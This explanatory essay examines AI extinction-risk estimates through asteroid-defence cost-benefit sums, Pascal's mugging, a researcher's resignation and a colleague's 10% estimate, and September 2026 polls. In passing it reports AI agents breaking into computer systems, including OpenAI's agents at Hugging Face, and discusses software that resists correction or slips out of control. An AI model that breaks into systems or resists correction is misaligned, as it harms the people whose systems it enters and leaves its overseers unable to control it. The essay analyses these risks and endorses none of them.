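The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner argued in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* that governments should apply cost-benefit analysis to very large but very unlikely disasters, including asteroid impacts. He also suggested inferring how likely a government thinks a disaster is from what it spends on prevention.

NASA spends about $160 million a year on planetary defence. Suppose that preventing a death is worth $1 million. US regulators use about ten times as much, but with their figure the sums for AI would soon exceed everything the world produces. At $1 million each, 8.2 billion lives are worth $8,200 trillion. The spending is then worthwhile if it removes an extinction risk of

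$160 million / $8,200 trillion ≈ 1 in 50 million per year

or about two in a million per century. That is close to Ord's estimate of the whole asteroid risk, and surveys also protect people from smaller impacts, so the budget looks about right.

The same method gives a rough idea of what it would be worth paying, once, to remove a tenth of the risk from AI:

| Risk | Expected deaths avoided | Worth paying |
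|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 820 | $820 million |
| 0.01% | 82,000 | $82 billion |
| 1% | 8.2 million | $8.2 trillion |
| 10% | 82 million | $82 trillion |

The first row shows what a modest effort would look like if AI were as unlikely as an asteroid to ruin humanity's future. The second treats LeCun's upper limit as if it were his best guess, and already comes to about 500 times NASA's yearly spending on planetary defence. At 1%, the sum is several times the total that the largest technology companies plan to invest this year. At 10%, it is well over half of the world's annual output. A person who believes the 10% figure and asks only for a small research programme must think that more money wouldn't help, or that nobody would agree to provide it.

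More spending might well not reduce the risk from AI. Engineers know roughly what another asteroid telescope would find, but nobody knows how to remove a tenth of the risk from AI at any price. The first few billion dollars would probably do more than the next few hundred billion. The table therefore shows the most that a successful measure would be worth, not a sensible budget.

Comparing this with present spending is difficult because AI safety has no budget line like NASA's. Much of the work happens inside companies, where training a chatbot not to help poisoners is both safety work and product development. The US$216 million that Canada and Germany awarded to Bengio's LawZero in September 2026 is more than NASA spends on planetary defence in a year, although LawZero will presumably spread it over several. The world therefore spends at least as much on AI safety as on asteroid defence.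 Even so, if spending were proportional to expected deaths, a 0.01% risk from AI would mean spending 100 times the asteroid budget, or $16 billion a year.

### When tiny probabilities justify anything

Jason Matheny, who later became head of RAND, extended the calculation in a 2007 paper by counting people who haven't been born yet. He supposed that humanity might last another 1.6 million years with ten billion people alive at a time, which makes 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of human life. A $20 billion defence system that halved a one-in-a-million risk from asteroids would save

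0.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 1.6 × 10¹⁶ = 8 billion years of life

at $2.50 each. Few hospitals can match that.

Under this arithmetic, almost no proposal for preventing extinction can be dismissed. If an inventor's absurd machine had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it, the machine would save an expected 16 million years of life, and a government that followed this reasoning would have to fund him before ambulances. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and it is the general form of the Pascal objection that Bengio faced. Once the stakes are large enough, the result depends almost entirely on a probability too small to estimate.

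If people ignored every probability below some limit, such as one in 100,000, they would rule out the search for large asteroids, which most people think is reasonable. The result would also depend on how they divided up the risk. A 10% chance of catastrophe over a century is only about three in a million on any given day, so somebody who applied the limit one day at a time would never do anything about it.

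Another response is that we need a reason to expect the action to help rather than harm. The inventor's machine might just as easily cause extinction as prevent it, and with no evidence either way, the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel out for asteroids, because we can calculate which way a spacecraft will push one. I think this explains why spending money on an asteroid with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting us seems prudent while paying the inventor seems mad, even though both probabilities are tiny.

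AI easily passes the test of size. A 1% risk is 10,000 times Ord's figure for asteroids, and homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. It is also large enough to justify a lot of spending even if future people are not counted (see the table of costs). Whether AI passes the other test depends on the policy. Few people think that research on controlling AI makes a catastrophe more likely, but Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would. Supporters of a moratorium have to show that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong. A 10% risk would make that question more important, but it wouldn't settle it.

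## How does the public understand the experts' warnings?

Most Americans who answered polls in September 2026 were worried that AI might threaten humanity, and about one in six thought AI was "almost certain" to destroy it. These answers show that the experts' warnings have reached the public, but nobody can convert the answers into a p(doom). About half of Americans are more afraid of what people will do with AI than of what AI will do on its own.

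### Two posts on X

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In a thread on X, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's developers seriously believed it could wipe out humanity before the decade was over. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied minutes later, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* He said Coxon was correct and put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade.

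Coxon's post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included a joke under its headline that this was slightly less than the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs.

Coxon and Hubinger made different claims. Coxon described what his colleagues thought could happen by 2030 and gave no probability, whereas Hubinger gave his own estimate for the years up to 2036. Coxon's later interviews, collected in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, could leave people with opposite impressions. On CNN he said there was no risk of extinction "right now", because the worst that current models could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control already" by the end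 of 2027. Both statements fit his view that the danger comes from future models and that those models are close, but someone who saw only one interview wouldn't know that.

Politicians reacted quickly. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and on 15 September he and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, headlined the same AI forum in Washington. Trump dismissed the warnings.

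### What did Hubinger's 10% mean?

Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a dreadful blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. The timing is a fair reason for suspicion, but investors who read that the company might help to kill them and had no plan for controlling superintelligence would have had a reason not to buy shares. The marketing theory fits Coxon even less well. He had left, he said that neither of his former employers was acting responsibly, and he suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would badly hurt AI companies' business.

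Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, has a different explanation. He was at Oxford when the effective altruism movement there was developing many of these fears, and he told Broad and Metz that too many people in the field now "interpret all events in light of this story". Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, similarly said that the discussion was framed before modern neural networks took off and that the framing hadn't changed since.

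They are right that many people in AI safety held their beliefs before there was much technology to fear. That is a reason to ask what evidence would change those people's minds, but making a forecast early doesn't make it worse. Habit also can't explain the alarm of Hinton and Bengio, which began only after they saw what language models could do. Korman's theory may better explain why people in the labs chat about extinction in percentages than why they fear it.

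Axios suggests that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Hinton has called his own number a gut feeling, which supports this. But the number can't express only uncertainty. When Hubinger wrote "more than 10%", he was at least claiming to know that the risk isn't small, since someone with no idea at all would have no grounds for excluding 1%.

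Outside the labs, people increasingly hear Hubinger's estimate as a safety alarm. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. Unlike many retellings, this comparison reflects that Hubinger was talking about future systems and considers the risk from present ones low. It is less fair about the number itself, because passengers would assume that Boeing's figure came from test flights and crash records, and Hubinger has no such data.

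Hubinger may still have meant his statement as an alarm. An engineer who says she has no idea whether a wing will hold is warning people because she is uncertain. Hubinger leads research on controlling AI and said his company wasn't clearly on track to control superintelligence, so the natural reading is that he was both unsure and frightened.

About half of Americans think that AI leaders who warn of extinction really believe it, while 26% call the warnings marketing, according to a Politico poll reported in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). This is a little surprising, because Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But people can distrust these leaders and still believe them when they say their own product is dangerous.

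### Four polls in two weeks

The London firm Public First ran Politico's poll five days after Coxon resigned, and three more national polls followed before the end of the month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the second poll. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes the third, which Ipsos conducted for Reuters. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample and dates for Quinnipiac's poll.

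| Poll | September 2026 | US adults (margin of error) | Subject of the question, as reported | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 | 2,064 (±2.2 points) | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | "Almost certain" 17%, "significant" 20%, "moderate" 26% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 (±2.5 points) | AI models acting on their own to harm people, and people using AI to harm others | Most worry about the first, and even more about the second |
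| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 | 1,277 | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they haven't |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 | 1,202 (±3.5 points) | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | "Very concerned" 38%, "somewhat concerned" 35% |

Quinnipiac's two answers add up to 73%, the same as the Reuters/Ipsos figure. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% also said that safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries. These are answers to three different questions, but someone skimming the news could think that several polls had confirmed one finding. The Straits Times' headline adds to the confusion by referring to "disaster", since "serious harm to society" could mean fraud or lost jobs.

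The answers a poll offers also affect how many people seem to want AI development to stop. When Politico's pollsters offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who choose a pause when the alternative is full speed would probably accept a milder option.

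CBS News found that very few Americans want to stop AI completely. Most want development to slow down, but most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Companies and governments also struggle to reconcile these two wishes.

### Why "almost certain" isn't a probability

"Concerned" is the least informative of the pollsters' words, because it combines how likely people think something is with how much they would mind it. A commenter under *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* made this complaint about an earlier YouGov question, which asked how concerned people were about the possibility that AI would end the human race. Bengio could answer "very concerned" because he thinks even a 1% risk is too high. Somebody else might expect AI to kill everyone but honestly say she doesn't worry much, because she thinks nothing will stop it.

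Quinnipiac's question also contained the words "could potentially", and a person who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely can still be somewhat concerned that it is possible. In an earlier survey, YouGov asked how concerned people were that a technology "will cause the end of the human race", and only 41% were very or somewhat concerned. That question covered every technology, including AI, so the figure should have been at least as high as Quinnipiac's 73% if wording and timing made no difference. News between the two surveys may explain some of the gap, but agreeing with "could potentially threaten" takes much less pessimism than agreeing with "will cause".

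"Moderate risk" seems closer to a probability, but its meaning depends on the danger. Few people would call a 5% chance of rain a moderate risk, but an operation with a 5% chance of killing a healthy patient would be very dangerous. When the danger is the death of all humans, some people may consider a one in a thousand chance moderate, and others may mean something like one in three.

Suppose somebody tries to convert Politico's results anyway. Let "almost certain" mean 95%, "significant" 20% and "moderate" 5%, and count everyone else as zero. The mean is then

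0.17 × 95% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.26 × 5% ≈ 21%

About three-quarters of this comes from the 17% who said "almost certain". The median answer is "moderate", so the median is 5% if "moderate" is counted as 5%, but 1% if it is counted as 1%, even though people's answers are the same. Comparing the public with AI researchers, who give actual numbers, is therefore close to meaningless.

"Almost certain" can still be misread, because Politico's poll was about whether AI could eventually destroy humanity, with no deadline. A person might be thinking of her grandchildren's lifetimes or of the next thousand years. Hubinger's 10% within a decade could even be the more alarming forecast.

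People who call extinction likely also don't act as if they expect it soon. Between 29 May and 3 June, The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. So among the voters who expected extinction, the share who didn't make AI a priority was

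25 / 27 ≈ 93%

Some members of the public who seem not to care about AI risk may think the danger is a long way off, or that no politician could do anything about it. Similarly, few AI researchers name existential risk as their main concern, even though many give it a probability of 10% or more.

Some of the gloomiest poll answers may express dislike of AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* takes Politico's poll as evidence of the "almost unfathomable depth of negative opinion about AI", and warns against treating majority opinion as a guide to the real risk. A person who is angry about data centres or worried about her job loses nothing by telling a pollster that AI will destroy humanity, so the pollster can't tell from her answer whether she would bet on it.

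### Did the warnings change anybody's mind?

Americans were worried well before Coxon resigned. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes towards AI had improved for two years but became less positive in 2026, especially among young adults.

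In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general, and 38% were very concerned. In September, 73% were concerned about what AI might mean for human survival, and again 38% were very concerned. The questions were different, so these figures don't show that concern fell, but they do suggest that the pollsters were mostly hearing from people who already disliked AI. Quinnipiac also asked in both months whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives, which is a better comparison, and the answers hardly changed.

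In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%. With samples of this size, a change of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. Even a larger rise would be hard to attribute to Coxon and Hubinger, because by then Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace and Sam Altman had agreed with him. Of those polled, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown.

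The clearest change in public opinion is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals and is almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

Politico's poll found a smaller gap. In it, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of people who voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (Blaze Media, 2026) reports that 17% of each group chose "almost certain". Democrats and Republicans differ more over what to do. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast in an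 Associated Press-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September. In the same poll, 80% of all adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to keep AI under human control.

### More afraid of people than of machines

Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Fifty-two percent said people and 33% said AI agents, even though the poll followed a summer of news about agents breaking into computer systems.

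One likely reason is that misuse is easier to explain. Most people have heard of fraud, hacking and propaganda, and can easily imagine criminals or dictators with better tools. Fearing an autonomous agent requires accepting that software can pursue a goal nobody gave it and resist correction, which even many AI researchers doubt.

Americans are also suspicious of powerful people in general. In Chapman University's latest yearly survey of fears, conducted in the spring, corrupt government officials ranked first, as usual. AI entered the top ten for the first time, with the fear that it would harm the political process third and the fear that it would hurt the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). People with these fears worry mainly about institutions, and AI gives them a new reason to worry.

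But Quinnipiac made people choose between the two dangers, so the 33% doesn't measure how many fear autonomous AI. CBS News didn't force that choice, and most Americans worried about both. The choice is also artificial for the danger Coxon described, in which companies race each other and then lose control of what they build. Someone who blames the companies for that could reasonably pick "people". The majority's view also has some expert support, since Bengio now thinks that a dictatorship built on AI is probably more likely than a loss of control.

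### An evening with Nate Soares

Polls can't show how people respond when they hear the argument that AI could cause human extinction at length. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, and published the results that month as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke about his book for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a physicist at the university, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised common objections, such as that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human text. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

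About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the study reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. The change in the median makes the effect look bigger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The median jumped because people could choose only from a few wide ranges, much as the AI researchers' median jumped from 5% to 10% because they like round numbers.

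How far people moved depended on how much they already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, in their own opinion | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All of these groups had started with similar estimates. Newcomers may have changed theirs most because they had the most to learn, or because they had never heard a good reply to Soares and had only an hour to think of one. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. Newcomers also became much more confident in their answers, which is a little worrying because they had heard only one speaker on one evening.

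The survey had no comparison group that heard a sceptic or simply answered the same questions twice. Some people may have raised their answers to be agreeable, although the survey was anonymous. The audience had also chosen to come, and 93% already thought that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who agreed with the same statement in 2024. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, so the answers are probabilities conditional on that assumption, not forecasts of what will happen.

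### Headlines and messengers

Melanie Mitchell and Andrew Ng have argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits, and then measured their concerns.

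The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't make the public worry less about other harms. It is weaker evidence about politicians and newspapers, which have limited time and space, and Mitchell's complaint was partly about them. Reading a headline in an experiment is also much less exposure than the weeks of coverage in September.

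People's reactions also seem to depend on who gives the warning. The consultancy Engagious tested arguments for worrying about catastrophic AI, and in the first round it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't, according to *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). The result fits the growing gap in YouGov's figures. However, Musk, Altman and Amodei are businessmen with something to sell, so conservatives might respond differently to a retired professor or a mathematician. People who follow the news also often hear such a warning alongside LeCun's denial, which could change how they respond.

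Engagious also found that, whether or not people worried about catastrophic risk, they supported all six policies it asked about, including a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis. If that is right, a politician who wants such a policy may not need to convince voters that AI could kill them.

### Why a new danger feels bigger

James Hammitt, the risk analyst who observed that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, told Broad and Metz that AI causes "huge social concern" because people don't understand it or feel that they control it. Both features appear in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science* in which the psychologist Paul Slovic described two main qualities that make a hazard frightening. One is dread, which is strongest when people feel they have no control, the worst case is a catastrophe, and the people in danger aren't the people who benefit. The other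 is how unknown the hazard is, which depends on whether it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, or slow to show its effects.

Slovic's best-known example was nuclear power. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts on risk ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths in a typical year fairly closely. The League members knew that nuclear power killed few people in a typical year, but they were also thinking about what could happen in a very bad one.

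AI has nearly all of these frightening qualities. Large asteroids have some, because an impact could be a catastrophe and ordinary people can do nothing to prevent it. But astronomers understand impacts well and can see most of the big asteroids coming, and nobody profits from an impact. Slovic's work suggests that if AI and asteroids were equally likely to kill everyone, people would be more afraid of AI.

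Part of that extra fear would be a mistake, since a risk isn't more deadly for being new, but some of it would be reasonable. Most people would object more to a neighbour who kept explosives in his garage than to lightning, even if both were equally likely to burn their house down, because the neighbour is choosing to put them in danger and could stop. The estimate for AI would also be less certain than the one for asteroids, even if the odds were the same. A one-in-a-million estimate for asteroids is based on evidence from craters and telescopes and is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 1,000, while the same estimate for AI could be.

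Slovic also noticed that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause far more alarm than a deadly train crash, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. People have drawn much bigger conclusions from the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which injured nobody, than from the Chelyabinsk meteor, which injured about 1,600 people in 2013. That may be reasonable, because astronomers already knew roughly how often such objects arrive and so learned fairly little about larger ones from the meteor, whereas hardly anyone knew what hundreds of AI agents would do together.

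If Hammitt is right, this fear could fade simply because people get used to AI. Chapman's researchers found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, although Marketplace notes that this might only mean that enthusiasts use it more. Drivers get used to cars too, but they can learn from millions of ordinary journeys, which are the same kind of event as the one they might fear. Years of asking a chatbot for recipes would make AI feel familiar to people but give them little evidence about superintelligence.
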